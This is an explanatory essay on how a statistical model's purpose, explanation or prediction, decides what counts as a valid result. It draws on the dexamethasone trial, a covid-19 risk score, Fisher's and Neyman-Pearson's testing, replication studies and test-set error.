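# Explanatory Statistics and Predictive Learning: How a Model's Purpose Decides What Counts as a Valid Result

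## Explaining, predicting and describing with the same data

Explanatory modelling uses a statistical model to test a claim about what causes an outcome, while predictive modelling uses one to predict the outcomes of new cases from their known features. Both use the same techniques and often the same data, but evidence that a model does one job well is poor evidence that it does the other well. As Shmueli described in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010), economists, psychologists and education researchers use statistical models almost entirely to test causal claims, and many assume that a model with high explanatory power must also predict well. Researchers in language processing and bioinformatics mostly want accurate predictions and give little attention to causes.

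### One hospital, two questions

In the spring of 2020, a British hospital treating covid-19 patients might have recorded each patient's age, sex, other illnesses, blood results, breathing support, drugs, and whether the patient left alive. The staff would want to use these records to learn whether dexamethasone, a common steroid, lowers deaths, and which newly admitted patients are likely to die. Both questions concern the same deaths, but predicting who will die may not show whether the drug helps.

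British researchers answered both questions within months, with different methods. To test the drug, Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) ran the RECOVERY trial, in which a computer assigned 2,104 hospital patients to dexamethasone plus usual care and 4,321 to usual care alone. Within 28 days, 22.9% of the first group and 25.7% of the second had died. For the forecast, Knight, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Risk stratification of patients admitted to hospital with covid-19*, used the records of 35,463 patients to build a score from 0 to 21 that a doctor can add up at the bedside. It uses eight facts available on arrival: age, sex, number of other illnesses, breathing rate, blood oxygen, level of consciousness and two blood measurements. Among 22,361 later patients, 62% of those who scored 15 or more died in hospital, compared with 1% of those who scored three or less.

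Neither result can replace the other. The score does not include treatment, so a doctor whose patient has 17 points learns that the patient is in great danger, but not whether dexamethasone would reduce it. The trial found a difference of under three percentage points, which saves a great many lives across a country but is almost useless for identifying the patients in most danger. If a doctor knows only which group a patient belonged to, the estimated risk moves from about 26 in 100 to about 23 in 100, whereas the score separates patients at 1 in 100 from patients at 62 in 100.

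### Samples, models and parameters

The population is the whole set of cases that a claim concerns, here perhaps everyone who enters a British hospital with covid-19. The sample is the part of the population on which the researcher has data. The data-generating process is everything that produced those data, including biology and doctors' decisions about whom to treat and test. For instance, hospitals collect routine blood samples in the early morning, so a test at an odd hour often means that someone is worried about the patient. According to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the time of day when a doctor orders a laboratory test predicts death, in some cases better than the test result does.

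A statistical model is a simplified mathematical account of how some variables relate to others. It contains parameters, unknown numbers that the researcher estimates from the sample. The most common kind is a regression, which expresses an outcome as a weighted sum of other variables:

risk of death = b₀ + b₁ × age + b₂ × drug

Here "drug" is 1 for a patient who received dexamethasone and 0 for one who did not. The parameter b₂ is then the difference in risk between treated and untreated patients of the same age. (For yes-or-no outcomes statisticians usually prefer a variant that keeps the risk between 0 and 1, but the parameters play the same part.)

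The two questions concern different parts of this equation. In *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?*, Cranmer and Desmarais (2016) explain that a researcher testing a theory wants to know the parameters, while a forecaster wants to know the value of the outcome. Someone asking whether the drug works looks at b₂, while someone asking about tonight's patients looks at the left-hand side and can accept a strange value of b₂ as long as the total is about right.

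### How good records can give the wrong answer about a drug

Suppose that a group of hospitals has records on 10,000 patients. As in the RECOVERY trial, 16% are on a ventilator, 60% are on oxygen only and 24% are on neither. These patients are not in a trial, so their doctors decide who gets dexamethasone. They give it to 90% of the ventilated patients, 50% of those on oxygen only and 10% of the rest. The patients are invented, but they die at the rates that Horby and colleagues observed. Among ventilated patients, 29.3% died with the drug and 41.4% without it. Among those on oxygen only, the rates were 23.3% and 26.2%. Among the rest, they were 17.8% and 14.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

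| Breathing support | Patients on the drug | Deaths | Patients not on the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 1,440 | 422 | 160 | 66 |
| Oxygen only | 3,000 | 699 | 3,000 | 786 |
| None | 240 | 43 | 2,160 | 302 |
| All patients | 4,680 | 1,164 (24.9%) | 5,320 | 1,154 (21.7%) |

The patients on dexamethasone died more often, so a regression of death on the drug alone would correctly calculate b₂ as plus 3.2 percentage points. Yet at these same rates, 22.9% of the 10,000 would have died if all of them had taken the drug and 25.7% if none had, so its true average effect is minus 2.8 points. The two figures differ because doctors gave the drug mainly to the sickest patients, who die more often with or without it. This is confounding, in which a third factor, here the severity of the illness, influences both who gets the treatment and who has the outcome.

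One remedy is to compare patients on the same breathing support by adding that variable to the regression. That works only if the hospitals recorded the confounder and the researcher knew to include it. Without that column, the same records could come from a region where the drug saves lives and goes to the sickest patients, or from one where the drug is harmful and doctors prescribe it regardless of how sick patients are. More records of the same kind would only make the wrong estimate more precise. In *Statistics in the Age of AI*, Sosa and Betancourt (2026) prove the general result that if two states of the world would produce exactly the same data but call for different answers, no method can converge on the right answer in both, however much of that data it has.

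The other remedy is randomisation, which assigns treatment by chance. In RECOVERY a computer made the assignment, and neither the doctor nor the severity of the illness could influence it. The two groups were similar at the start, with 15% of the dexamethasone group and 16% of the usual-care group on ventilators. By chance, the dexamethasone group was still 1.1 years older on average, and the researchers corrected for that. They also excluded from the comparison any patient whose doctor thought the drug clearly necessary or clearly unsafe, so the result strictly applies only to patients whose doctors were unsure about the drug.

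The misleading figure is still useful for prediction. In the hypothetical hospitals, patients on dexamethasone are more likely to die than patients who are not, and if the records don't show who received breathing support, the drug chart is a fair substitute.

A forecaster can also check whether such a clue works. Researchers usually divide the data into a training set, which they use to build the model, and a test set, which they use only to measure its errors. Cranmer and Desmarais point out that when the data are split at random, the two sets can be expected to share only the data-generating process, so a model that merely fits the accidents of the training set will do badly on the test set. Knight and colleagues instead divided their patients by date, building the score on those recruited up to 20 May 2020 and testing it on those recruited later. Among patients with 15 points or more,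 66% died in the first group and 62% in the second. Both groups consisted of hospital patients, and Knight and colleagues warn against using the score on people in the community, whose risk is lower.

A causal estimate from ordinary records can't be checked against observed outcomes, because nobody sees the same patient both with and without the drug. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, conclude that no measure computed from the data can establish the accuracy of such an estimate, even if every variable is perfectly measured. Researchers have to support it with randomisation or with what they know about how the data arose.

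### Shmueli's definitions

Shmueli defines explanation and prediction more exactly, along with a third purpose, description. Explanatory modelling applies statistical models to data to test causal hypotheses about constructs. A construct is what a researcher wants to measure, and a recorded variable stands in for it. For example, an economist may hold that health insurance increases people's demand for health services, but demand isn't recorded directly, so the economist counts visits to the doctor. Predictive modelling uses any kind of statistical model or algorithm to predict new or future observations, whether or not anyone can interpret how it reaches its predictions. Descriptive modelling summarises the structure of the data compactly, with little or no causal theory and without aiming to predict new cases.

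Shmueli's notation distinguishes explanation from prediction. In a theory, a construct 𝒳 causes a construct 𝒴 through some function F, so that 𝒴 = F(𝒳). The researcher has only the recorded variables X and Y and a statistical model f that gives the average value of Y for each value of X. In explanatory work, f has to match F as closely as possible, since otherwise the researcher can't use f to test the theory. Predictive work involves only X, Y and f, and the researcher uses f to predict Y accurately. Shmueli argues that because recorded variables measure constructs imperfectly, the best f for one purpose need not be the best for the other.

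In the invented hospitals, the death rate was 3.2 percentage points higher among patients on the drug. This difference is correct as a description and has some value in predicting deaths. As an estimate of the drug's effect, it has the wrong sign, because the drug lowers the death rate.

Hernán and colleagues call the word "explanatory" somewhat misleading for the causal task, since a randomised trial can measure an effect while the mechanism behind it stays unknown. They call the task counterfactual prediction, which means predicting what would have happened if the world had been different. The objection is fair, since RECOVERY measured deaths without showing how the steroid prevents them. In Shmueli's sense, though, a trial that tests whether a drug lowers deaths is explanatory even if the mechanism is unknown.

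### Four contrasts

Shmueli sorts the differences between explanatory and predictive work under four pairs of terms, the first of which is causation and association. In explanatory modelling, the researcher assumes that X causes Y and intends f to represent that causal relationship, whereas predictive modelling needs only an association between X and Y. Hernán and colleagues illustrate this difference with a single database of pregnancy health records. To predict which infants will die, an algorithm can use anything recorded beforehand, including birthweight, which is an excellent predictor. To find out whether smoking in pregnancy causes infant deaths, the researcher must adjust for factors such as alcohol, diet and prenatal care, but not for birthweight, because smoking itself lowers it. Adjusting for birthweight produces a well-known paradox in which smoking appears to protect babies of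 low birthweight. An algorithm that uses only associations cannot distinguish birthweight from a true confounder.

The second pair is theory and data. An explanatory model takes its form from the theory under test, so a researcher may keep smoking in a model of a disease even when its effect is unclear in the sample. A forecaster chooses variables based on the data, and may drop one with a real but small effect if that improves the predictions. Knight and colleagues cut 41 candidate variables to eight, largely by how well each helped to predict death. The two approaches differ in degree, since medical knowledge of pneumonia and influenza had supplied many of the candidates.

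Explanatory work is also retrospective, in that it tests existing hypotheses, while predictive work is prospective. Shmueli's example is wine. The barrel affects how a wine turns out, so anyone who wants to explain the quality of a finished wine should include the barrel's characteristics. A buyer who wants to predict that quality while the grapes are still on the vine can't use them, however well they account for past vintages, because the wine has not yet gone into a barrel. For the same reason, the covid-19 score uses only facts that a hospital has on the day a patient arrives.

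The last pair is bias and variance. Bias is error from a model of the wrong form, and it remains even when estimates from many samples are averaged. Variance is how much the estimated model would change from one sample to the next. A researcher testing a theory tries above all to keep bias down, because a biased b₂ misstates the effect. A forecaster wants to reduce the total error from both sources, and will accept some bias if doing so reduces variance by more. Knight and colleagues made this trade when they used a form of regression that shrinks its parameters towards zero. The shrinkage distorts each parameter a little but makes the score depend less on which patients happened to be in the data.

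### Valid for what?

These differences affect what evidence a researcher must produce. Shmueli notes that validating an explanatory model means checking that it represents the theory and fits the data, relying heavily on significance tests, while validating a predictive model means checking how it does on new cases. Sosa and Betancourt compare description, prediction, causal inference and decision, and find that each has its own target, assumptions and standard of success. They call it target substitution when an analyst or an AI system answers an easier question than the one asked. In their example, the question is whether a treatment reduces mortality, and the answer given is the treatment's coefficient in a predictive model. The plus 3.2 would be the same kind of coefficient.

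The philosopher Wendy Parker calls the wider position the "adequacy-for-purpose view". On her account, as summarised in *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026), a model that matches reality well is adequate only if it also suits its user, the method and the circumstances of its use. For statistics this means that a result is valid for a particular inference or use, and a claim of validity is incomplete unless it specifies which. A researcher who says that dexamethasone lowers deaths needs to argue that only the drug and chance separated the two groups. A researcher who offers a forecast needs to report its errors on patients whose data were not used to build it, drawn from the kind of patients on whom doctors will use it.

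## Significance tests and the control of error

Once a computer has assigned patients at random, only the drug and chance can explain a difference between the groups. A significance test measures how easily chance alone could produce such a difference. Two kinds of test arose between the world wars. Ronald Fisher used his to weigh the evidence against a single hypothesis, while Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson looked for rules that would seldom lead people to wrong decisions. Textbooks later merged the two, and many people now believe that Fisher designed his tests to control the risk of a wrong decision, an aim he rejected.

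### Fisher's p-value

Fisher worked from 1919 to 1933 at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station. According to *The Rise of Null Hypothesis Significance Testing (NHST)* (Ting, 2026), researchers there kept facing the question of how to interpret the result of a new kind of experiment. Fisher's method starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that the researcher tries to reject. In a fertiliser experiment, the null hypothesis might be that fertilised and unfertilised plots yield the same. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis were true.

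Suppose that a trial gives a new drug to 200 patients and usual care to another 200, and that 120 recover with the drug and 100 without it. If the drug does nothing, all 400 patients have the same chance of recovery, and the best estimate of that chance is 220 in 400, or 55%. The calculation is then:

standard error = √(0.55 × 0.45 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.0497

z = (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.0497 ≈ 2.01

The standard error is roughly how far apart the two recovery rates typically fall by chance, and the observed gap of 10 points is 2.01 standard errors. Chance differences follow a bell-shaped curve very closely, and about 4.4% of the area under that curve lies at least 2.01 standard errors from zero in either direction, so the p-value is about 0.044.

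Fisher took a small p-value as evidence against the null hypothesis, with smaller values giving stronger evidence. In his early writing he used 0.05 as a rule of thumb. Ting shows that he later insisted that "no scientific worker has a fixed level of significance" for every occasion, and that researchers must consider each case in light of what else they know.

The p-value of 0.044 measures how surprising the data would be if the drug were useless. Because the calculation assumes that the drug is useless, it can't give the probability that this is true, though readers often interpret it that way. Fisher (1935), in *The Logic of Inductive Inference*, held that mathematical probability is not an adequate measure for every kind of uncertain inference. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the benefit either. A trial with 20,000 patients per arm (treatment group) and recovery rates of 55.5%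 and 54.5% would give the same z and the same p-value as this one, but the benefit would be a tenth as large.

### Neyman and Pearson's rules

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, doubted that a small probability amounts to evidence. They used an example from the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, a group of stars that look close together. An astronomer might calculate how improbable this would be if the stars were scattered at random, and conclude that they form a system. But distance varies continuously, so any exact distance between two stars, near or far, has a probability of zero, and improbability alone cannot identify the remarkable cases. Neyman and Pearson concluded that no test based on probability can by itself provide valuable evidence about the truth of a particular hypothesis.

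They instead offered "rules to govern our behaviour". Someone who follows such a rule can make a type I error, rejecting a true null hypothesis, or a type II error, failing to reject a false one. The type I error rate, α, is how often the rule rejects the null hypothesis when it is true. Power is how often the rule rejects the null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true.

Lowering one risk usually raises the other. Neyman and Pearson compared the problem to Laplace's question of how many judges in a court should have to vote for conviction. Requiring more votes protects the innocent but also frees more of the guilty. They wrote that the right number depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine, on the danger from released criminals, and on current ethical views. An investigator can use mathematics to control and minimise the risks of error, but has to decide how to balance them.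 Neyman (1957) described the usual practice of treating type I errors as more important and holding their rate down to a level the experimenter chooses freely. So the customary 5% has no mathematical basis, and a regulator that approves drugs by such a rule is choosing a balance of risks on behalf of patients.

Fixing α still leaves countless possible rules. A researcher could roll a twenty-sided die and reject the null hypothesis whenever it lands on 1. That rule has a type I error rate of exactly 5%, but it also has a power of 5%, because it ignores the data. Neyman and Pearson looked for the rule with the greatest power among all those with the same α. Their answer, now called the Neyman-Pearson lemma, covers the case of two fully specified hypotheses. Let p₀(x) be the probability of the data x under the null hypothesis and p₁(x) their probability under the alternative. The most powerful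 rule is:

reject the null hypothesis when p₀(x) ≤ k × p₁(x)

The researcher chooses the constant k so that the rule rejects a true null hypothesis with probability α. The rule rejects the null hypothesis when the data are among those most probable under the alternative relative to their probability under the null.

The proof is short. Each possible set of data on which a rule rejects adds p₀ to the type I error rate and p₁ to the power, so a researcher with a fixed α to spend should start with the data that add the most power for their cost. Now compare the lemma's rule with any rival that has the same α. Let A be the data on which only the lemma's rule rejects, and B the data on which only the rival does. Because the two rules have the same α, A and B are equally probable under the null hypothesis. Writing P₀ and P₁ for probabilities under the two hypotheses,

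k × P₁(A) ≥ P₀(A) = P₀(B) ≥ k × P₁(B)

The first inequality holds because every point in A satisfies the lemma's condition, and the last holds because no point in B does. So P₁(A) is at least as large as P₁(B), and the rival can't have more power.

In the trial, the null hypothesis might be a 55% chance of recovery in both groups, and the alternative 60% with the drug and 50% without. The observed recoveries are about 7.6 times as probable under the alternative. This ratio rises almost in step with the gap in recoveries, so the best rule is very nearly to reject when the drug group is far enough ahead. For the average of normally distributed measurements, Neyman and Pearson showed that the ordinary test is the most powerful one against every alternative on the same side of the null hypothesis. No single rule is best against alternatives on both sides, so researchers usually combine two one-sided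 tests and give each half of α. (Classifiers that hold one kind of mistake below a fixed rate rely on the same lemma.)

A poor choice of rule can lose considerable power. Neyman and Pearson compared two tests of whether a population with a known average has a larger standard deviation than supposed. Both tests used five observations and an α of 1%. When the true standard deviation was twice the supposed value, the test that measured distances from the known average missed the difference in 42% of samples, while the test that measured distances from the sample's own average missed it in 49%.

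Power also determines how large a trial should be. With 200 patients per arm and α at 5%, the trial rejects the null hypothesis only if the gap in recovery rates exceeds about 9.75 points. If the true rates are 60% and 50%, the observed gaps scatter around 10 points and only about half of them clear that threshold. The power is about 0.52, so the trial would nearly as often miss the benefit as detect it, although the drug would help one extra patient in ten. For a power of 80%, the number of patients needed in each arm is about:

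n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.10² ≈ 385

Here 1.96 is the cut-off on the bell curve for an α of 5%, and 0.842 is the extra margin that raises the power from 50% to 80%.

### How often a rejection is wrong

Setting α at 5% does not mean that 5% of rejections are wrong. Suppose researchers test 1,000 effects, each in a trial like this one, and 100 of the effects are real.

| | Effect is real | No effect |
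|---|---|---|
| Test rejects the null hypothesis | 52 | 45 |
| Test does not reject it | 48 | 855 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

The 45 false rejections are 5% of the 900 useless treatments, as expected when α is 0.05, but they are 46% of the 97 rejections. Raising the power to 80% would lower that share to 36%. With the original power, it would be about 9% if half of the 1,000 effects were real. Results that only just reach significance are more likely to be false than the average rejection. Among results in this field with a p-value very close to 0.044, about 70% would be false.

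The error rate α describes what a testing rule will do before anyone has seen the data, so it does not carry over to a particular result. Neyman (1956), in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*, pointed out that the probability of getting exactly one head in two throws of a fair coin is a half. After someone has thrown two heads, it is nonsense to say that two equals one with probability a half, because the probability applied only while the number of heads was unknown. To say how likely it is that a particular drug works, a researcher also needs to know what proportion of similar drugs work.

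For most research nobody knows that proportion, and the 100 in 1,000 above is invented. Neyman and Pearson wanted tests that did not depend on it. They noted that where one rule is best against every alternative, even knowing exactly how probable each alternative is would not give a better test. This applies to choosing a rule, but someone interpreting a rejection still has to guess the proportion or do without a probability that the rejection is correct.

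### The exchange of 1955 and 1956

Twenty years after Fisher and Neyman fell out, they argued about these matters in print. In *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction*, Fisher (1955) complained that others had reinterpreted significance tests as a kind of "acceptance procedure", like a factory's inspection of batches of goods. He objected to the phrases "repeated sampling from the same population", "errors of the second kind" and "inductive behavior". A long-run error rate has a concrete meaning for a factory that judges batch after batch, but a scientist usually wants to know what one experiment shows. Fisher also argued that nobody can calculate the frequency of type II errors from the null hypothesis alone, and that the idea would never have come up if people had not confused science with inspection.

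Neyman agreed that the null hypothesis alone is not enough and replied that this was the reason for stating alternatives. Scientists who design an experiment have at least a rough idea of what else might be true, and once they state the alternatives precisely, the error rates follow. Neyman used power to derive the best test, to compare tests, and to judge whether a failure to reject counts as confirmation of the null hypothesis.

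Neyman also used one of Fisher's warnings against him. Fisher had called it a well-known fallacy to conclude from a test that the null hypothesis is established. Yet in the early 1930s, Fisher and his colleagues had recommended field trials of several fertilisers at once with three or fewer repetitions. If a test found no significant interaction, meaning that one fertiliser did not significantly change the effect of another, they analysed the results as though there were none. Neyman had shown in 1935 that with three repetitions this could mislead far more often than the significance level would lead one to expect. The example is awkward for Fisher because the danger can be seen only by calculating the type II error rates that he thought had no place in science.

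Pearson's reply, *Statistical Concepts in Their Relation to Reality* (1955), had a different tone. Fisher had adopted a suggestion that the trouble began when Neyman reinterpreted Fisher's tests in industrial terms. Pearson called this historically incorrect and wrote that "the original heresy, as we shall see, was a Pearson one!" According to *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006), the heresy was the introduction of alternative hypotheses, which Pearson wanted as a sounder basis for choosing a test. The philosopher Deborah Mayo (1992) had already argued that Pearson never held the accept-or-reject view that critics attack, although he did want to control error rates.

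The 1933 paper partly supports both sides. Neyman and Pearson wrote of rules for behaviour, which fits Fisher's description, and Neyman later argued that "inductive behavior" was a better term than inductive reasoning. But they also allowed an investigator to remain in doubt, or to accept a hypothesis with more or less confidence. In a footnote, they set aside the case in which someone uses accepted samples and discards rejected ones, as a factory does, because it raises other considerations. Fisher was more accurate about Neyman than about Pearson.

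In 1993 the statistician Erich Lehmann, who had been Neyman's student, asked whether the Fisher and Neyman–Pearson approaches to testing are one theory or two. He concluded that their philosophies differ but that they complement each other in practice, so a statistician can combine the best of both. For instance, a researcher can choose a test for its power and then report the exact p-value, which Lehmann had recommended because it lets readers apply whatever significance level they prefer. Mayo (2018) goes further and calls the supposed incompatibility of the two approaches a misleading "mythical history". Ting, by contrast, treats them as theoretically incompatible, following the psychologist and historian of statistics Gerd Gigerenzer. The two camps agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether a long-run error rate can support a conclusion about a single case.

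### Severity

Mayo and Spanos argue that a test's error probabilities can help us judge the evidence in a particular case, provided we use them to assess how severely the data have tested a claim. They imagine a student who scores very high on an exam so hard that someone who had not mastered the material would almost never do so well. Neyman would justify inferring that she has mastered it on the ground that people who draw such inferences are rarely wrong. Mayo and Spanos think the score is evidence about this student, because she would very probably have scored lower if she had not mastered the material.

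A claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have produced data that agree with it less well if the claim were false. The severity is that probability, calculated for the observed result. Someone who finds no significant effect can use severity to see what the result rules out. In their example, researchers take 100 measurements with a standard deviation of 2, and the null hypothesis is that the true average is no more than 12. The test rejects it if the sample average exceeds about 12.4. The sample average is 12.3, so the test does not reject, and a "Ms. Rosy" infers that the true average is at most 12.1. But if it were 12.1, a sample average above 12.3 would occur only 16% of the time, so her claim passes with a severity of 0.16. The claim that the average is at most 13 passes with a severity of 0.9997.

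Neyman had used power for a similar purpose, and advised against treating a failure to reject as confirmation unless the test had a high chance, such as 95%, of detecting an appreciable error. Mayo and Spanos call this too coarse, because power is the same for every non-significant result, whether it fell far below the cut-off or just missed it.

The same reasoning applies to a rejection. For the trial with 120 and 100 recoveries, the severities are:

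| Claim about the drug | Severity |
|---|---|
| It raises the recovery rate | 0.98 |
| It raises it by more than 2 points | 0.95 |
| It raises it by more than 5 points | 0.84 |
| It raises it by more than 10 points | 0.50 |

So the trial is good evidence for some benefit but poor evidence for a benefit as large as the one observed. A statistician could get these figures from ordinary confidence limits. Severity mainly ties each figure to a definite claim, which discourages people from taking "significant" to mean that the trial supports the full 10 points.

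Severity does not solve the problem of the 1,000 effects. The claim that the drug has some effect passes with a severity of 0.98, yet about 70% of results like this one in that field are false. Critics who think evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis consider this a serious defect. Mayo and Spanos reply that error rates are meant to measure how well a test has probed a hypothesis, not how probable the hypothesis is. Their reply is consistent, but a patient deciding whether to take the drug also wants to know the probability.

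### What a valid result requires

Every number so far depends on a model of how the data arose. The common assumptions Ting lists include random sampling or random assignment, independent observations, and reporting that does not depend on the p-value. If these assumptions fail, a p-value can still be calculated, but it no longer has its usual meaning.

The independence assumption is easily violated. Suppose the trial had assigned whole wards of 20 patients to the drug or to usual care, and patients on the same ward were slightly alike in their chances of recovery, with a correlation of 0.05. The true standard error would be 1.4 times the one calculated above. The z would fall from 2.01 to 1.44, and the p-value would rise from 0.044 to 0.15.

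Random assignment matters even more for a causal claim. In the invented hospital records, 24.9% of patients on dexamethasone died, compared with 21.7% of those without it, which gives a z of about 3.8 and a p-value of about 0.0002. The death rates do differ, but doctors gave the drug mainly to the sickest patients, so anyone who reads the small p-value as proof of harm has the effect backwards. Mayo and Spanos warn against inferring a substantive hypothesis from a statistical one in this way, since a test showing that people's average blood lead concentration is above some value does not show where the lead came from.

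The other requirement is that researchers fix the rule before they see the data. The type I error rate depends on what the rule would do with all the data that might have turned up, so a rule that changes with the data has a different rate. If researchers test after every 40 patients per arm and stop as soon as p falls below 0.05, a useless drug will appear to work in about 14% of trials. If they measure five unrelated outcomes and report whichever one is significant, the figure is about 23%. Ting notes that the economist and mathematician Cournot described something close to these practices, now known as p-hacking, in 1843.

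### The ritual and the forking paths

Researchers can invalidate a significance test even if they run only one analysis and do nothing dishonest. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this problem the garden of forking paths. Suppose the trial's results look best among women over 60. A researcher finds this medically plausible, runs a single test on that group, and gets a p-value of 0.03. If the benefit had appeared among younger men instead, the same researcher would have found that plausible and tested them. In effect, the researcher was following a rule of testing whichever group looked most promising, and that rule has an error rate well above 5%.

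Much of this branching happens before the test, when researchers clean the data, exclude cases and construct variables. In *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026) report on 67 teams that tried to reproduce the results of 64 articles from a leading psychology journal using the original data. The teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles when they started from the final dataset, but only 28.4% when they started from the raw data. Outsiders therefore often can't retrace the steps in between, so they can't check whether the researchers' choices depended on the results.

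Many researchers learn testing in a way that makes this worse. Gigerenzer and his colleagues describe the standard procedure, null hypothesis significance testing, as the offspring of a "forced marriage". It combines Fisher's null hypothesis and p-value with Neyman and Pearson's decision to reject or not, but leaves out Fisher's insistence on judgement and Neyman and Pearson's requirement to state an alternative and consider the power. Gigerenzer calls it a social ritual that relieves researchers of the responsibility of making substantive judgements. Ting adds that it succeeded partly because American universities expanded enormously after the Second World War and needed a method that people with uneven training could apply in the same way everywhere. The procedure spread easily because it removes context, which a statistician would see as a defect. Misunderstandings have also persisted.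 Ting cites surveys from several countries, including one of German psychology professors and students, in which many respondents misread the p-value.

### What replications found

If only significant results reach print, readers see the 97 rejections from the earlier example but not the 903 non-significant results. The best recent evidence on the consequences comes from SCORE, an American government programme that involved 865 researchers (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). One of its studies, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026), repeated tests of 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The replications produced a significant result with the original pattern for 55.1% of the claims, or 49.3% of the papers when each paper counted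 equally. For a further 9.7% of the papers, the replication was significant but showed an opposing pattern.

Tyner and colleagues also estimated that 89.6% of 3,066 claims in a subsample of 200 papers were significant. Such a high share would be unlikely if researchers published every test they ran, because the significant share could not exceed the tests' power even if every effect they looked for were real. Either researchers almost never test a false idea and almost never miss a true one, or the results were selected before publication.

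These results do not show that half of the original claims were false. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, but selecting significant results for publication can inflate the original estimates even when the effects are real. In the trial with 200 patients per arm, the drug group needs at least 20 more recoveries than the other group for p to fall below 0.05. If the true benefit is 5 points, or 10 recoveries, the power is about 17%, and every significant result in the drug's favour overstates the benefit at least twofold. Another team might believe the published 10 points and plan a replication with 900 patients per arm, which would detect a benefit of that size 99% of the time. With a true benefit of 5 points, its power would be only about 57%, so it would fail to detect the benefit about 43% of the time. The replications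 in SCORE had a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effect sizes, but their power to detect the true effects would be lower if the original estimates were inflated.

The verdict also depends on how one defines success. Across the 13 measures that Tyner and colleagues applied, success rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, tested such measures in a numerical study and found that, at typical sample sizes, one original study and one replication often contain too little information to determine whether the replication succeeded. Methods that combine each pair and correct for bias in the original study gave estimates much closer to the replication's result than to the original's. Across methods, they rejected the hypothesis of no effect in 59.2% to 81.3% of the pairs, so many of the effects are probably real but much smaller than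 the journals reported.

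## Error on unseen cases as the test of a predictive model

A forecast that a patient will die turns out right or wrong within weeks, so researchers can judge a predictive model by its errors on cases they did not use to build it. Under a few conditions, this check comes with a guarantee that holds even if the model describes the data-generating process poorly. The conditions often fail, sometimes without the researchers noticing.

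### Loss, empirical error and expected error

A loss function assigns each prediction a penalty that depends on the actual outcome. For yes-or-no predictions, the most common is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. For quantities, such as the number of days a patient will spend in hospital, the loss is often the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, so a four-day error gets sixteen times the penalty of a one-day error.

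Let f be the model, x the known features of a case, y its outcome and ℓ the loss. The empirical error is the average loss over n test cases:

R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The expected error is the average loss over the whole population from which the test cases come:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here X and Y are the features and outcome of a randomly picked case, and E means the average over all such picks. If a model misclassifies 2,000 of 10,000 test patients, its empirical error under the zero-one loss is 20%. A hospital that plans to use the model cares about the expected error, which covers future patients. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) treats the test score as a measurement of the expected error.

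Someone has to choose the loss, and the choice can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose that 25% of patients die. A model that predicts survival for everyone is wrong 25% of the time. A more useful model flags 80% of the patients who will die, but also 30% of those who will survive, so it is wrong 27.5% of the time. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a missed death as a loss of 10, the average loss is 2.5 for the first model and about 0.73 for the second. Mathematics doesn't determine how much worse one mistake is than another, just as it doesn't determine the choice of α in Neyman and Pearson's tests.

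### Errors about claims and errors about cases

Significance tests also have error rates, but these concern something else. Li and Tong (2020), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing Versus Machine-Learning Binary Classification*, illustrate the difference with covid-19. Whether a gene's activity in the blood differs between infected and uninfected people is a question about a population, and a researcher answers it once, by combining measurements from many people. Whether a particular patient is infected is a question about one case. A classifier, which is a model that sorts cases into categories, answers it separately for every patient. (A covid-19 "test" in the everyday sense is a classifier.)

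A researcher can count a classifier's mistakes by testing it on patients whose true condition is on record, but can't count a significance test's mistakes, because no one can look up whether a null hypothesis is true.

Very strong evidence about a population can go with very weak predictions about individuals. For example, a blood marker might average 0.2 standard deviations higher in patients who will die than in those who will survive, and follow a bell curve in both groups. With 10,000 patients in each group, the averages would typically differ by about 14 standard errors, and the p-value would be far below one in a trillion. Yet the best rule based on this marker alone, which predicts death whenever the marker is above the midpoint between the two averages, is right for only 54% of these patients. More data would hardly help, because the two curves overlap almost completely. Calling the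 marker a "significant predictor" describes a difference between group averages, from which a doctor can learn very little about an individual patient.

Li and Tong point out that if researchers could measure everyone in the world, a valid test would have a power of 100%, but a classifier could still make mistakes, because two patients with the same measurements can have different outcomes.

### When a test score estimates expected error

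Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together justify treating the empirical error as an estimate of the expected error. The test data must be independent of the model, the test cases must be independent draws from a single population, and there must be enough of them.

The test cases must be independent of the model, so they cannot be the cases it was trained on. A model that stored every training record and looked up the outcome would have zero error on those records but could not predict anyone else's outcome. Test cases also lose their independence if they influence the model indirectly, for example when a researcher drops a variable after seeing that it worsens the test score.

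A test score estimates a model's error on the population from which the test cases were drawn. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, describe how the American standards institute NIST collected handwritten digits for training from two thousand Census Bureau employees and digits for testing from five hundred high-school students. A score on the students' digits would have estimated the error on students' handwriting. The MNIST dataset was built by mixing digits from the two sources and splitting them again, so a score on MNIST estimates the error on further digits from that mixture and is not evidence about the error on doctors' handwriting.

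The test cases also have to be independent. Suppose 10,000 test cases are scans of 1,000 patients, ten scans each, and the model tends to get all of a patient's scans right or all of them wrong. The test then estimates the error rate only slightly more precisely than 1,000 independent cases would.

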